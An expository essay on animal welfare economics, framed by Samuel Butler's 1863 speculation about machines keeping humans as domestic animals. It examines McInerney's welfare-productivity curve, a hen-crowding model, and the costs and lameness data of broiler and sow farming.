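# When a keeper's payoff depends on the wellbeing of the animals it keeps

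## What a keeper gains and what an animal needs

People keep animals for meat, milk, work and company. Whether a keeper's need for these things protects the animal is a question for farm economics and animal welfare science. The same question would apply to humans if they one day lived under more capable machines that needed them.

### Butler's letter of 1863

Samuel Butler argued in his 1863 letter *Darwin Among the Machines* that machines would treat humans kindly if they came to keep them as people keep domestic animals. Butler was living in New Zealand, and *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that he got hold of Darwin's new book *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived there. The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed the letter on 13 June under the pseudonym Cellarius.

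Butler's argument starts from the idea that machines evolve, with human choice doing for them what natural selection does for animals and plants. Because people keep making machines better at regulating themselves, he expected machines to eventually surpass their makers. Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler thought this need not be a bad life, since people treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep "on the whole, with great kindness" and give them whatever experience shows to be best for them. He even held that eating meat had added more to the happiness of animals than it had taken away.

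Butler expected the same from machines because he thought they and people would need each other. If every animal in Great Britain except man died and all foreign trade stopped at the same moment, he argued, the loss of human life would be fearful. Machines would fare as badly or worse if mankind disappeared, because they depend on people to build new machines, fuel them, repair them and dispose of the wrecks. They also could not eat people as people eat sheep. Butler concluded that the interests of the two races were inseparable, and that man would probably be better off as a domestic animal than in his "present wild state".

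He made this conditional, because machines depend on man for the survival of their kind only until they have reproductive organs of their own. Butler thought that day remote, but he noted that machinery already helped to make machinery and that people were eager for more of it. The letter then reverses course and ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler restated the condition more broadly in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, where nobody need worry about man's happiness "so long as he continues to be in any way profitable to the machines". An enemy of machinery reports this view in order to reject it.

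So Butler doubted that the dependence would last, but he was sure it would produce kindness while it did. His evidence was how people treat their animals, which can be checked.

### Keeper, payoff and wellbeing

A *keeper* is whoever controls the living conditions of an animal or a person and gains from keeping them. The *payoff* is everything the keeper gains, whether money, work, affection or status, minus what the keeper gives up to keep them. *Wellbeing*, which scientists usually call welfare, is how well life goes for the animal or person being kept. It consists of their health, their feelings and their chance to do what they are motivated to do.

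The *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* of the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) defines welfare as an animal's physical and mental state in relation to the conditions in which it lives and dies. To have good welfare, an animal must be healthy, comfortable, well nourished and safe. It must also be free of pain, fear and distress, and able to behave in ways that are important to its physical and mental state.

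Payoff and wellbeing need separate definitions because keepers often confuse them. According to *What Are the Positives*, an interview study with livestock farmers, farmers almost everywhere judge their animals' welfare by how much they produce, because they reason that an animal will not produce if it is badly cared for or unhappy. The study cites research that partly supports this, in which grooming brushes for dairy cows and friendly contact between pigs contributed to output. But measuring wellbeing by output assumes that the two never differ. *Language Should Reflect Biological Knowledge* takes welfare to cover all of an animal's attempts to cope with its environment, not only the aspects that raise production.

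### How to tell how an animal is faring

Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, points out that researchers can only infer what an animal feels from what they can measure.

Health records, which cover deaths, disease, lameness, injuries and body condition, are the easiest to collect. A lame animal is worse off on almost any view of welfare. But health signs can miss a good deal. Mason gives the example of weight loss, which is a valid sign of suffering in some illnesses but a poor one in others, where the animal declines too fast to lose weight or fluid building up in its abdomen hides the loss.

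Behaviour can reveal wants that a health check would miss. Laying hens kept on bare wire mesh go through the motions of dust bathing even though they have no dust. The European Food Safety Authority's 2025 opinion *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* uses these hens to illustrate a behavioural need, a behaviour that arises mainly from causes inside the animal, so the animal tries to perform it even where the surroundings make it pointless. Mood is harder to assess. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* reviews one method, the judgement-bias test. Typically, the experimenter teaches a dog that a bowl in one place holds food and a bowl in another place does not, then puts a bowl halfway between them. Researchers read a slow approach to the middle bowl as a sign of low mood, because the dog seems to expect no food.

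In a preference test, the animal chooses between options, such as two kinds of bedding, and the experimenter records where it goes. A stricter version makes the animal work for what it wants and uses the effort it will make to measure how strongly it wants it. The European opinion credits this approach to Dawkins, who reduced welfare to the question "is the animal healthy and does it have what it wants?" *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* warns that animals do not always choose what is best for their health, and that a preference for something does not prove that they suffer without it. These tests also assume, as *A functional framework for a comprehensive study of welfare in fishes* points out, that an animal in an artificial environment can still weigh up what it perceives and decide in its own interest.

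Since every measure has gaps, Mason proposes five checks on whether a sign means what it appears to mean:

- it occurs in humans who report the feeling in question;
- it occurs when animals face something that they avoid if they can;
- it occurs in circumstances that would have threatened the survival or breeding of their wild ancestors;
- it changes when the animal receives a drug known to alter the feeling;
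- it rises and falls with other signs that researchers have already validated.

For instance, mice that lose their mothers too early mouth the cage bars repetitively more often, which supports bar-mouthing as a sign of poor welfare under the third check. Each check rests on a different assumption, so a sign is more trustworthy if it passes several.

### Why a large population proves little

None of these measures depends on the number of animals. Butler's letter doesn't clearly separate the claim that man will continue to exist under the machines from the claim that he will live well under them, and only the first is about numbers. The size of a kept population shows how many animals its keepers find worth having. A farmer who replaces every animal that dies has a herd of constant size, whatever the death rate.

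Welfare is a condition of the individual animal, so *Animal Welfare Certification Schemes in a Knowledge Society* favours measures that inspectors take from the animals themselves over lists of the space, feed and equipment that the farm provides. A keeper can profit from keeping more animals even as their welfare declines. According to *Animal welfare and efficient farming*, when farmers put more chickens raised for meat into a given space, financial returns rise, but so do lameness, bruising and scratching.

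The same point applies to Butler's remark about meat. He was presumably thinking that demand for meat leads to many animals being born that otherwise wouldn't have been. That adds to the happiness of animals only if their lives are good on balance, which we can't determine by counting them.

### McInerney's curve

John McInerney, an agricultural economist at the University of Exeter, devised a diagram that relates the keeper's payoff to the animal's wellbeing, and explained it in his lecture *Animal welfare* (McInerney, 2002). The horizontal axis shows the animal's productivity, which stands for the human benefit, and the vertical axis shows its welfare. As productivity increases, welfare rises to a peak and then falls more and more steeply.

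Point A, at the left-hand end, is the wild state, where nobody tries to get anything from the animal. It finds its own food and faces predators, disease and bad weather. When people domesticate it, they feed and shelter it, treat its illnesses and keep predators away. Its yield and wellbeing rise together until point B, where wellbeing peaks.

Keepers have no particular reason to stop at B, because the animal can still produce more. They get the extra output by regulating its life more closely, breeding it for yield and treating it increasingly as a component of a production process. Each further gain in output lowers its welfare. At C the animal cannot survive the strain, and the farm's income collapses. McInerney noted in 2002 that many people thought some systems were already close to this point. Their examples were meat chickens that develop fluid in the abdomen, and high-yielding dairy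 cows with persistent udder infections, lameness and infertility.

The remaining two points depend on human attitudes. McInerney argued that if nobody cared about animals, it would be rational to farm as close to C as was prudent. Modern societies do not accept that, so they set a legal minimum, D, and treat anything below it as cruelty. Farmers who care only about income settle at D, as do shoppers who are indifferent, uninformed or too poor to choose. A few hobby farmers and well-off buyers with strong principles would choose B. Most people would choose a point between the two, E, where a slightly lower food bill no longer makes up for their discomfort at how the animal lives.

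Both of these points can move. Harvey and Hubbard (2013), in *Reconsidering the political economy of farm animal welfare*, use the European Union's ban on battery cages as their example. The ban raised the minimum welfare standard for laying hens and reduced productivity somewhat, but Harvey and Hubbard expect producers to recover part of that loss as they adapt to the rule.

The line is steep beyond B. Where farming is most intensive, the last small gains in output have reduced the animal's wellbeing the most, so a keeper could restore a good deal of it by giving up a little output. McInerney (2016), in *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value*, estimated how this would affect shoppers. The farm accounts for about a quarter of the retail price of food on average, so a 10% rise in farm costs would add something like 2.5% to the shop price. But the improvement does not happen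 by itself, because the animal's welfare is what economists call a free good, something the keeper can use up without paying for it. McInerney expected people to overuse it as they overuse other free goods.

### How far to trust the curve

McInerney called the diagram "a conceptual framework, not an empirically derived relationship". He placed real farms on it by judgement, with housed meat chickens near the bottom of the slope, intensive dairy and pig farms a little above them, and outdoor pigs and grass-fed beef higher still. Harvey and Hubbard considered turning the curve into a statistical tool but found that they lacked both an agreed measure of welfare and data that recorded welfare and productivity together. The University of Reading's *Higher animal welfare brings home the bacon for UK farmers* describes a tool, built for the British government, that scores welfare out of 100 and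 may provide such a measure.

Studies comparing farms have found only weak evidence of this curve. In *The Relationship between Animal Welfare and Economic Performance at Farm Level*, Henningsen, Czekaj and colleagues (2018) compared the finances of randomly sampled Danish pig herds with the results of unannounced welfare inspections. They found a weak and, if anything, slightly positive link, and in the working-paper version they conclude that management has a major influence on both welfare and finances. *The Relationship between Animal Welfare and Farm Profitability* reports curves that rise and then fall for laying hens in China, but they fit the data poorly.

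These results are weaker evidence against the curve than they might seem to be. Harvey and Hubbard redraw it as a frontier, the best combinations of welfare and output that current knowledge allows, and many farms fall short of it. A badly run farm can improve both its animals' lives and its income. Comparisons across farms therefore mix differences in competence with the trade-off itself, so they cannot show what happens when one well-run farm pushes its animals harder. The support for the downward slope beyond B comes from McInerney's reasoning and particular cases such as the crowded chickens, and the slope may be steeper for some species than for others.

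Another problem is the vertical axis, which has to show an animal's actual wellbeing if we are to judge how the animal fares. McInerney labelled it *perceived* welfare because he held that people act on what they believe about animals, and in 2016 he denied that welfare is an attribute of animals at all. His view reasonably explains why people pay for free-range eggs, but it doesn't describe the hen's condition, since a hen with a broken bone is in the same state whether or not her owner has noticed. The keeper's belief about an animal's wellbeing should therefore be treated as a separate quantity, which may be wrong.

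### Where Butler's argument holds

Butler was right between A and B, where a keeper who needs an animal gains by feeding, sheltering and nursing it, even without affection for it. His argument fails past B, although the keeper depends on the animals as much as ever. A chicken farmer needs a flock to earn an income, but that need gives him no reason to improve any one bird's life if the improvement would cost him more than it brought in.

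A keeper's need for an animal, even a permanent one, is therefore not enough to determine how the keeper will treat it. The treatment also depends on where on the curve the payoff will hold the animal, whether the keeper is a farmer, a dog owner or a machine. A keeper who considers only the payoff stops where a little more output would cost as much as it earned, and that point may lie well beyond B.

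## How to test whether a keeper gains from wellbeing

### The claim that profitable animals are happy animals

Livestock producers often judge welfare by output, and also claim that profit and welfare rise together. *Animal Welfare Economics* (Lusk and Norwood, 2011) quotes a common saying among them: "Profitable animals are happy animals". If they are right, the keeper's self-interest is enough to protect the animals.

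Stanley Curtis, an animal scientist at the University of Illinois, gave this view its academic form and called it the performance axiom. According to The Pig Site's *Performance Traits Best Measure of Animal Welfare* (2007), Curtis held that nobody can objectively measure an animal's feelings, even in a laboratory, and that people can't manage what they can't measure. Because they can measure how much an animal produces and how well it breeds, he took these rates, relative to the animal's predicted potential, as the best indicator of its state. He also thought a drop in performance gives early warning that something is wrong.

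In *Animal welfare and efficient farming*, Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, lists seven ways better welfare can pay financially. Fewer animals die, and the survivors cost less to treat. Treating a sheep for footrot relieves its lameness and improves its body condition, the number of lambs it has and their growth. Better welfare can also make the product worth more. Chickens with ulcerated feet fetch less in the Far East, where people eat the feet, and gentler handling before slaughter improves meat quality.

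Some other benefits are less certain. Calmer animals may need fewer antibiotics, because long-lasting stress can weaken the immune system, though Dawkins calls this more speculative. Chickens with good welfare are less likely to carry the bacteria that give people food poisoning. Farmers who are happy with how their animals live are likely to inspect them more often, and they find it easier to keep good staff. Shoppers may also pay more, but Dawkins doesn't rely on this, because people who say in telephone surveys that they'll pay extra for cage-free eggs often buy the cheapest ones in the shop.

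*A scoping review of (dis-)incentives for animal welfare-improving farming practices* (2025), which covers the economic literature, found that better indoor environments can benefit both health and productivity. On small mountain dairy farms, *Assessing the impact of biosecurity practices and animal welfare* found that each additional point on a welfare index was associated with about €160 more in sales per cow per year. The R² was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit.

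### The return on the next improvement

A dairy farmer can't tell from that figure alone whether to raise the score by another point, because it gives the extra sales but not the extra cost. Raising the score would pay if the next point cost €100 per cow but not if it cost €200, however closely sales and welfare are correlated across farms.

The general rule is that a keeper improves an animal's conditions until the extra output, plus any value the keeper places on the wellbeing itself, equals the extra cost. Let *c* stand for the conditions, such as space, bedding or hours of care. Let R(c) be the income from the animal's output, V(c) the value that the keeper places on its wellbeing, and C(c) the cost of the conditions. A prime marks the change that a small further improvement would bring. The keeper stops where

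R′(c) + V′(c) = C′(c).

This assumes that further improvements eventually bring diminishing returns. The keeper gains by doing more for the animal if the left side is larger, and by doing less if the right side is larger.

V is there because keepers may want an animal to fare well even when this earns them nothing. There is some evidence that farmers do. *Relationships between farmer well-being and the welfare of their animals*, a scoping review, collected 94 pieces of evidence and found that 93 linked better animal welfare with better wellbeing in farmers. But a farmer who is coping well may also look after animals better, so the count doesn't measure how much a farmer would pay for an animal to fare well.

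Even a keeper with a large V will stop slightly short of the point where the animal fares best if further improvement costs anything and no longer raises output. At that point, further improvement adds nothing to the animal's wellbeing, so V′ is zero and there is no gain to offset the cost. Lusk and Norwood similarly conclude that, for profit alone, it pays to give an animal less than it would prefer whenever space, feed, bedding, labour or medicine is costly. An affectionate keeper may stop very close to the point where the animal fares best, and an indifferent one far from it.

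The *marginal return to wellbeing* is what the keeper gains from one more unit of wellbeing, starting from the present level. Most of the benefits that Dawkins lists come from fixing serious problems, such as footrot or ulcerated feet, and lie on the rising part of McInerney's curve. A farmer who has already cured the footrot can't gain from curing it again, and the next available improvement may be hiring a second shepherd.

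Dawkins accepts this for space, naming lower stocking density as one of the most expensive improvements for producers. The scoping review of farming practices found that operating costs discouraged nearly every kind of improvement. Uehleke and colleagues point out that the balance of costs and benefits depends heavily on the individual farm, and this uncertainty may deter farmers who dislike risk.

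### A barn full of hens

Lusk and Norwood used a hypothetical egg producer to show how far profit and wellbeing can diverge even when output follows wellbeing closely. The producer has a barn of fixed size and must decide how many hens to put in it. A hen with too little room is unhappy and lays poorly. With too much room, she is lonely and spends energy on walking that could have gone into eggs.

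If S is the space per hen in square inches, each hen lays E eggs a year and has wellbeing W, where

E = aS + bS², with a = 4.667 and b = −0.01556,

W = 4.7S − 0.014S².

Wellbeing peaks at about 170 square inches per hen. Laying peaks at about 150, where each hen produces 350 eggs a year. The two curves have a correlation of 0.99, so in this case Curtis would be almost exactly right about individual hens. A producer who wanted the most eggs from each hen would give her about 150 square inches, which would put her wellbeing only about 1% below its peak on the model's scale.

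But the producer earns money from the whole barn. Let T be its floor space, 50 million square inches. It then holds N = T/S hens. An egg sells for P_E, 10 cents, and each hen costs P_H, one dollar. Profit is

N(P_E·E − P_H) = T(P_E·a + P_E·b·S − P_H/S).

More room per hen has two effects on this sum. The middle term falls, because b is negative: the barn yields fewer eggs per square inch when fewer hens occupy it. The last term improves, because the producer has fewer hens to pay for. Profit is highest where a small change in S makes these effects cancel:

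P_E·b + P_H/S² = 0, which gives S = √(P_H / (−b·P_E)).

With Lusk and Norwood's prices, this is √(1/0.001556), or about 25 square inches. The barn then holds 1.97 million hens instead of 333,000. Each lays only 108 eggs, but the barn produces about 213 million eggs a year instead of 116.5 million. Its profit rises from about $11.3 million to $19.4 million, while a hen's wellbeing falls to 28% of its peak.

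At this optimum, the correlation between laying and wellbeing doesn't help the hen. Suppose the producer gave every hen one more square inch. Each would lay almost four more eggs a year, which would bring in about $733,000 across the barn. But the producer would have to remove some 75,000 hens to make room, and those hens together earned about $736,000 after their costs. So the producer leaves the barn as it is, even though each hen's laying and wellbeing would rise steeply with more space.

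The formula for S contains neither of the numbers that describe wellbeing, so changing them would alter how much the hens suffer but not how many the producer keeps.

### How realistic the barn is

Lusk and Norwood present their numbers as illustrations, and 25 square inches per hen is impossible in practice. In theoretical models of crowded chickens published in *Animal Welfare*, Appleby took the area of a hen as 475 square centimetres, about 74 square inches. The egg curve in the barn model is wrong at this level of crowding, because it still predicts eggs from a hen with a third of the space her body takes up. A more realistic curve would drop sharply before that point, and the keeper would stop crowding the hens sooner.

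A trial with real hens shows the same incentive to crowd them at less extreme densities. In *Effect of Cage Density on the Performance*, Rios, Bertechini and colleagues (2009) put 10, 12 or 14 hens into cages of the same size at a Brazilian university, giving each bird about 70, 58 or 50 square inches. From 25 to 44 weeks of age, hens in the 10-bird cages laid on 95.4% of days and hens in the 14-bird cages on 93.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A cage of 14 therefore produced 37% more eggs than a cage of 10. In the 10-bird cages 1.25% of hens died, compared with 6% in the 14-bird cages.

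These percentages correspond to one dead hen out of 80 and about seven out of 112, so the exact death rates are not reliable. For the producer, though, the comparison strongly favors crowding. Over the 20 weeks, each cage of 14 yielded about 500 more eggs than each cage of 10, with less than one additional dead hen. The researchers replaced hens that died, which kept the crowded cages full, and a producer with spare birds could do the same.

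Crowding reduced laying more clearly in older hens, but the loss was still small compared with the gain from having more of them. Rios and colleagues recommended 12 hens per cage up to 45 weeks and 10 after that, based on how well individual birds laid and survived. A producer who looked only at income per cage would prefer 14, unless the feed and birds for the four extra places cost more than the extra eggs were worth.

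Curtis's indicator works well in the model but poorly in the trial. Anyone who checked the performance of a hen in the model would notice that she was in trouble if she laid only 108 eggs out of a possible 350. But more productive hens don't necessarily make the model's barn more profitable. In the Brazilian cages, laying hardly changed during the first 20 weeks, so a farmer who watched only the eggs would have had little warning of the deaths.

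### Why a costlier hen gets more room

Since the producer pays for each hen, her cost is what limits the crowding. If hens were free, the formula would give them no space at all. Raising her cost while leaving the egg price and the barn unchanged gives these results:

| Cost per hen | Most profitable space (sq in) | Hens in the barn | Eggs per hen per year | Wellbeing, as a share of its peak | Barn profit |
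|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25 | 1.97 million | 108 | 28% | $19.4 million |
| $10 | 80 | 624,000 | 274 | 73% | $10.9 million |
| $20 | 113 | 441,000 | 329 | 89% | $5.7 million |

When a hen is expensive, the producer wants more eggs from each one and gives her more room to lay them. But space rises only with the square root of the hen's cost, so a hen that costs ten times as much gets a little over three times the room. She would get the full 150 square inches only if she cost $35, which is all the revenue from her eggs, so the producer would make no profit and have no reason to keep her.

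A higher egg price has the opposite effect. If eggs sold for 20 cents and hens still cost a dollar, the most profitable space per hen would fall from 25 to 18 square inches, because each additional hen would bring in more money for the same cost. So in this model, an animal is safer when the keeper has to spend a lot on another animal to get more of the product, not simply when the product is valuable.

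### Cowen on trading with animals

A keeper might treat an animal better if it gave something in return. The economist Tyler Cowen explored this idea in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Does trade with animals remedy market failure?*, which contains part of a draft paper. A farm animal that became a pet could offer affection, and a farmer who expected to enjoy that affection would keep more animals as pets.

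Cowen argues that a disposition towards loyalty can make an animal behave much as a conscious trader would, even if it doesn't understand the bargain, and that dogs may have acquired such a disposition by evolving alongside people. Someone who buys a dog, unlike someone who buys a lizard, gets a fairly credible promise of good behaviour. The owner can enforce the bargain by getting rid of an animal that misbehaves or gives too little back.

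Cowen doubts that this helps most farm animals. They have difficulty showing that they would make docile and loving pets, and households have room for only so many pets even if the animals cost nothing. They also can't earn a better life on the farm, because farmers already take the maximum yield from them and an animal that lives in a large hall until slaughter doesn't need to cooperate. In his words, "even if animals can trade, often they have nothing to offer". The published paper, *Market failure for the treatment of animals* (Cowen 2006), therefore treats the number of animals in badly run sectors as a market failure.

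A crowded hen in the barn does have something to offer the producer, since she could lay 242 more eggs a year with enough room. The producer doesn't give her that room because other hens in the same space lay more between them, so the barn is already at its maximum yield. Giving her more room would pay only if those other hens were scarce or expensive, or if she could supply something they couldn't. A dog supplies something other dogs can't when its owner is attached to that particular dog.

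The owner also has more power than the dog to enforce Cowen's bargain. An owner can get rid of a disappointing dog, but a badly treated dog can usually only become worse company. If the owner doesn't mind that, the dog can't make the owner keep the bargain.

### Six questions to ask about a keeper

Outsiders can rarely calculate R′, V′ and C′ for a real keeper, but they can ask six questions about what determines these quantities and look for signs of a bad answer.

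1. Does the keeper count income per animal or per unit of space? In the barn model, a producer with a limited number of hens and unlimited free space would give each one 150 square inches. A producer with a limited barn and cheap hens gives her 25. The same problem arises with anything else the keeper is short of, including labour: Dawkins notes that even free-range sheep can fare worse when one shepherd has to watch more of them. The sign of a bad answer is that the keeper goes on adding animals although each one then produces less.

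2. Does output still rise with wellbeing at the margin? A farmer's good yields don't settle this, because they may reflect improvements made long ago. The useful evidence comes from changing the present conditions and seeing what happens. WATTAgNet's *Egg output higher in lower-density enriched colonies* (2014) describes such research at Michigan State University, where hens with at least 116 square inches laid slightly more than hens with less. A slight rise may not pay for the room. The sign to look for is an animal's health or behaviour getting worse while its output stays almost the same, as happened with the deaths in the Brazilian cages.

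3. Who bears the loss when an animal falls ill, breaks down or dies? Only losses that reach the keeper enter the keeper's calculation. If chickens carry *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, much of the harm falls on the people who eat them. Even a loss that does reach the keeper may be too small to matter: Dawkins notes that one dead chicken has little economic effect on a farm that may rear over three million birds a year. It is a bad sign if the person who decides how the animals live earns the same whether or not they stay well.

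4. Can the keeper see the wellbeing? A keeper can't respond to suffering that goes unnoticed, however much the keeper cares. Lagoda, Moak and colleagues (2026), in *Animal welfare and sustainability in pork production*, interviewed four pig managers and six veterinarians in Canada and the United States. They mostly judged welfare by visible physical signs, such as injuries and poor body condition, along with treatments and deaths. Only one manager and three of the veterinarians mentioned the freedom to behave naturally when explaining what welfare meant to them. Ten people can't represent the industry, but their answers show how a caring keeper might overlook boredom or frustration. Better monitoring can help: cameras that track how a flock moves can detect lameness and infection before a person would. A keeper who checks only things that also affect output probably isn't seeing the rest.

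5. Can the keeper change the animal so that the payoff no longer needs its wellbeing? This is *decoupling*, and it can undo a tie that used to protect the animal. Hens in cages sometimes injure one another by pecking, which costs the farmer birds. According to the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA), this often makes beak trimming necessary. A trimmed beak does less damage, so the farmer loses fewer hens without having to change the conditions in which they live. Breeding can work differently. Selecting hens according to how well their cage-mates survive has reduced deaths from pecking, which spares the birds as well as the farmer's income. The sign of decoupling is that the keeper's losses disappear while the conditions that caused the animal's trouble remain.

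6. Does any outsider enforce a minimum? The pig managers and veterinarians interviewed by Lagoda and colleagues rarely adopted practices with upfront costs unless somebody required them to. Competition helps to explain this. In a comparison of hen housing summarised by UC Davis, cage-free eggs cost 30 to 40% more to produce than eggs from traditional cages, so a farmer who switches alone must find buyers willing to cover the difference. A written standard isn't always an outside one. Purdue Extension's *Cage-free Egg Production* cites a guideline of 67 to 86 square inches per caged hen from United Egg Producers, which is the egg farmers' own organisation. A minimum can also cover the wrong thing: in the UC Davis comparison, cage-free hens had stronger bones but died at more than twice the rate of the others. The bad sign here is that the keepers write the standard themselves, or that nobody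 independent comes to look at the animals.

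## Meat animals: income counted per shed, not per animal

Farmers who raise chickens or pigs for meat usually have fixed floor space and can buy young animals cheaply. The egg producer in Lusk and Norwood's barn was in the same position and gained by crowding. Meat farmers can also gain from faster growth, because it lets them refill the shed sooner.

### What sets a chicken farmer's income

Chickens raised for meat are called broilers. Their growth rate rose from 25 to 100 grams a day in 50 years, according to *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008). Fast growth saves feed because a bird uses part of what it eats to stay alive, and a faster-growing bird reaches its selling weight in fewer days.

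*Costs and implications of the European Chicken Commitment in the EU* (Gittins, Douglas and Townsend, 2024) compares the costs of standard chicken production and production under the European Chicken Commitment, a set of higher standards that welfare groups wrote for food companies. The Commitment allows at most 30 kg of live bird per square metre and requires slower-growing breeds. The study was done for AVEC, the European association of poultry processors and traders, which has an interest in showing that reform is expensive.

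| | Standard production | European Chicken Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Chick (eurocents per bird) | 41.2 | 47.2 |
| Feed | 167.1 | 194.9 |
| Capital and interest | 21.0 | 34.7 |
| Other costs | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| Total cost per bird | 273.7 | 333.7 |
| Birds sold per m² per year | 155.8 | 98.4 |
| Meat per m² per year (kg) | 211.3 | 118.3 |

In the standard system, the farmer puts about 22 chicks on each square metre. At 31 days, when each weighs 1.8 kg, the flock is close to the limit of 39 kg per square metre. The farmer then thins the flock, selling some birds so the rest have room to grow to 2.7 kg by day 40. The next flock arrives after ten days of cleaning, so the farmer raises about 7.3 flocks a year in each shed.

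Gittins and colleagues assume an average shed of 2,025 square metres. It would take about 44,500 chicks at a time and sell 315,000 birds a year, averaging 2.41 kg each. If the farmer receives €1.20 per kilogram of live bird, each bird brings in €2.89 and costs €2.74, which leaves a profit of 15 cents. The shed's annual profit is about €48,500.

### What one dead or lame bird costs

If a bird dies on the last day, the farmer loses the €2.89 it would have sold for. If it dies in the first few days, the farmer saves its feed and loses about €1.22. Either loss is too small to justify treating a single bird, because ten minutes of a worker's time costs €3 at €18 an hour.

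The farmer can allow for deaths by buying extra chicks at 41 cents each. The budget already includes extra chicks, implying that about 3% die before sale.

Deaths affect the farmer's income more when there are many of them. One more percentage point of mortality in every flock would cost the farmer between €4,000 and €9,400 a year for this shed, depending on when the birds died. The higher figure is almost a fifth of the shed's profit. So the farmer has good reason to prevent infections, overheating and anything else that kills many birds at once.

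If the buyer pays by weight, a lame bird that still reaches its selling weight costs the farmer nothing. The farmer loses money only if the bird eats too little, dies early or has damage that makes the slaughterhouse reject part of it.

Crowding, on the other hand, brings in money. European Union law allows up to 42 kg per square metre on farms that meet certain conditions. Going from 39 to 42 kg would let this farmer sell about 24,000 more birds a year. They would add €8,800, or about 36 cents each, which is the usual 15 cents of profit plus the 21 cents of capital cost that the farmer has already paid for the shed. If crowding didn't slow the birds' growth, almost 1% more of them would have to die near slaughter age to cancel the gain.

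### How many birds are lame

Knowles and colleagues' survey for the British government covered five companies that together raised more than half of the United Kingdom's chickens. Eighteen trained assessors visited 176 flocks about three days before slaughter and watched at least 250 birds walk in each flock. They scored each bird from 0 (walks normally) to 5 (cannot stand). *Assessment of Welfare Problems in Broilers* describes a score of 3 as an obvious defect that impairs movement. A bird that scores 4 takes only a couple of steps before sitting down, even when someone drives it forward.

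At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of the birds scored 3 or higher, and 3.3% scored 4 or 5. Earlier experiments with painkillers suggest that birds scoring 3 or higher can be in pain. The survey probably understated the problem, because two large companies declined to take part and the sample contained too few of the older birds that remain after thinning. The companies also had a policy of culling severely lame birds before slaughter.

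The survey linked lameness mainly to growth. The average score worsened by 0.048 for each extra day of age and improved by 0.079 for each extra hour of darkness, when birds eat less. Flocks that received dusty or broken feed pellets walked better, probably because they ate less. Density had a smaller effect. Raising it from 39 to 42 kg per square metre would worsen the average score by about 0.04. Switching from the worse-walking of the two main commercial breeds to the other would improve walking as much as removing 18.5 kg of birds from every square metre.

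These are associations between flocks, so they can't prove what caused the lameness. But nearly all are in the same direction, and Knowles and colleagues concluded that the changes that would help the birds' legs would probably also reduce growth and production.

At one of the five companies, only 8.5% of birds scored 3 or worse on the first visit, compared with 23 to 30% at the others. So a company could have far fewer lame birds and still compete in the same market. Part of the lameness elsewhere may have come from poor management or a poor choice of breed, which companies could correct without giving up much income.

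### Trials of fast and slow breeds

Comparisons since 2008 have mostly favoured slower-growing birds. *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* (AL-Saeedi, Thøfner and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which fast-growing birds scored 0.65 points worse for walking and were more likely to have sore skin where their feet and legs touched the litter. The evidence on deaths is mixed. One study found that fast-growing birds had about twice the risk of dying after the first week, but another found no link between growth rate and mortality.

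AL-Saeedi and colleagues examined deaths in 33 flocks on eight Danish farms in 2023 and 2024. Four farms kept Rustic Gold, a slower-growing breed, at 36 kg of birds per square metre. The other four kept Ross 308, a fast-growing breed, at 33 or 41 kg. Each weekday morning, farmers collected the first four birds they found dead and, if there was one, a bird they had killed for health reasons. Pathologists dissected 2,508 of these birds.

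| | Rustic Gold, 36 kg/m² | Ross 308, 33 kg/m² | Ross 308, 41 kg/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age at slaughter | 41 days | 34 days | 34 days |
| Deaths after the first week | 2.17% | 2.31% | 1.92% |
| Dead birds with an enlarged heart | 20.1% | 34.1% | 34.7% |
| Dead birds with fluid in the abdomen | 4.7% | 10.1% | 8.3% |

The differences in mortality were not statistically significant. The slower-growing birds lived a week longer, though, so their deaths were spread over more days. Kidney disease and peritonitis, an inflammation of the abdominal lining, were also more common among the slower-growing birds that died.

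In these results, crowding did not noticeably increase deaths and a slower-growing breed did not noticeably reduce them, so neither finding gives the farmer in the shed budget a reason to change. Because the pathologists examined only dead birds, the study can't show how the other 98% walked or felt. The two breeds also lived on different farms, so it is hard to separate the effect of the breed from the effect of the farmer.

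Slower-growing birds are also lighter at any given age, which makes the breeds harder to compare. *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics* assessed both breeds at about 2.2 kg, which the fast birds reached at 36 days and the slower ones at 49. A different mineral supplement and a raised platform improved the leg bones and growth performance of both breeds. Some improvements can therefore help both the bird and the farmer, even in a fast-growing breed.

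### Why the parents go hungry

A broiler needs to live for only about six weeks, but its parents have to live for more than a year and breed. The parents have the same large appetite, and if they ate as much as they wanted, they would become too heavy, mate and lay poorly, and die more often. Farmers therefore ration their feed, most severely while the birds are growing up.

Rationing makes the parents healthier and more productive but leaves them hungry for much of their lives. Dawkins asks whether an animal is healthy and has what it wants, and rationing helps with the first but not the second. Feeding the parents freely would relieve their hunger but cause diseases linked to being overweight. The farmer can't solve this by managing the birds better, because the conflict comes from the breed. Parents of slower-growing breeds generally need less rationing.

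### Larger litters of pigs

Pig farmers often measure success by the number of piglets each sow rears in a year. A sow takes up space and eats feed whether she rears many or few, so breeders have selected for larger litters.

If *n* piglets are born alive and a share *m* of them die before weaning, the farmer has *n*(1 − *m*) piglets to raise or sell. Suppose a sow has 12 piglets and 10% die. She weans 10.8 and loses 1.2. If breeding raises the litter to 16 and the death rate to 18%, she weans 13.1 and loses 2.9. More than twice as many piglets die, yet the farmer has 2.3 more per litter to raise or sell. The death rate would have to exceed 32.5% before the larger litter left the farmer with fewer piglets.

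More piglets die in large litters because each tends to be smaller and weaker at birth, and the sow may not have enough teats for all of them. Farmers can move the surplus to a nurse sow, one that has finished rearing her own litter. This saves piglets but keeps the nurse sow nursing for longer. *Assessing Animal Welfare and Farm Profitability in Cow-Calf Operations* (Ahmed, Alvåsen and colleagues, 2021) cites Swedish research that associates nurse sows with higher profits.

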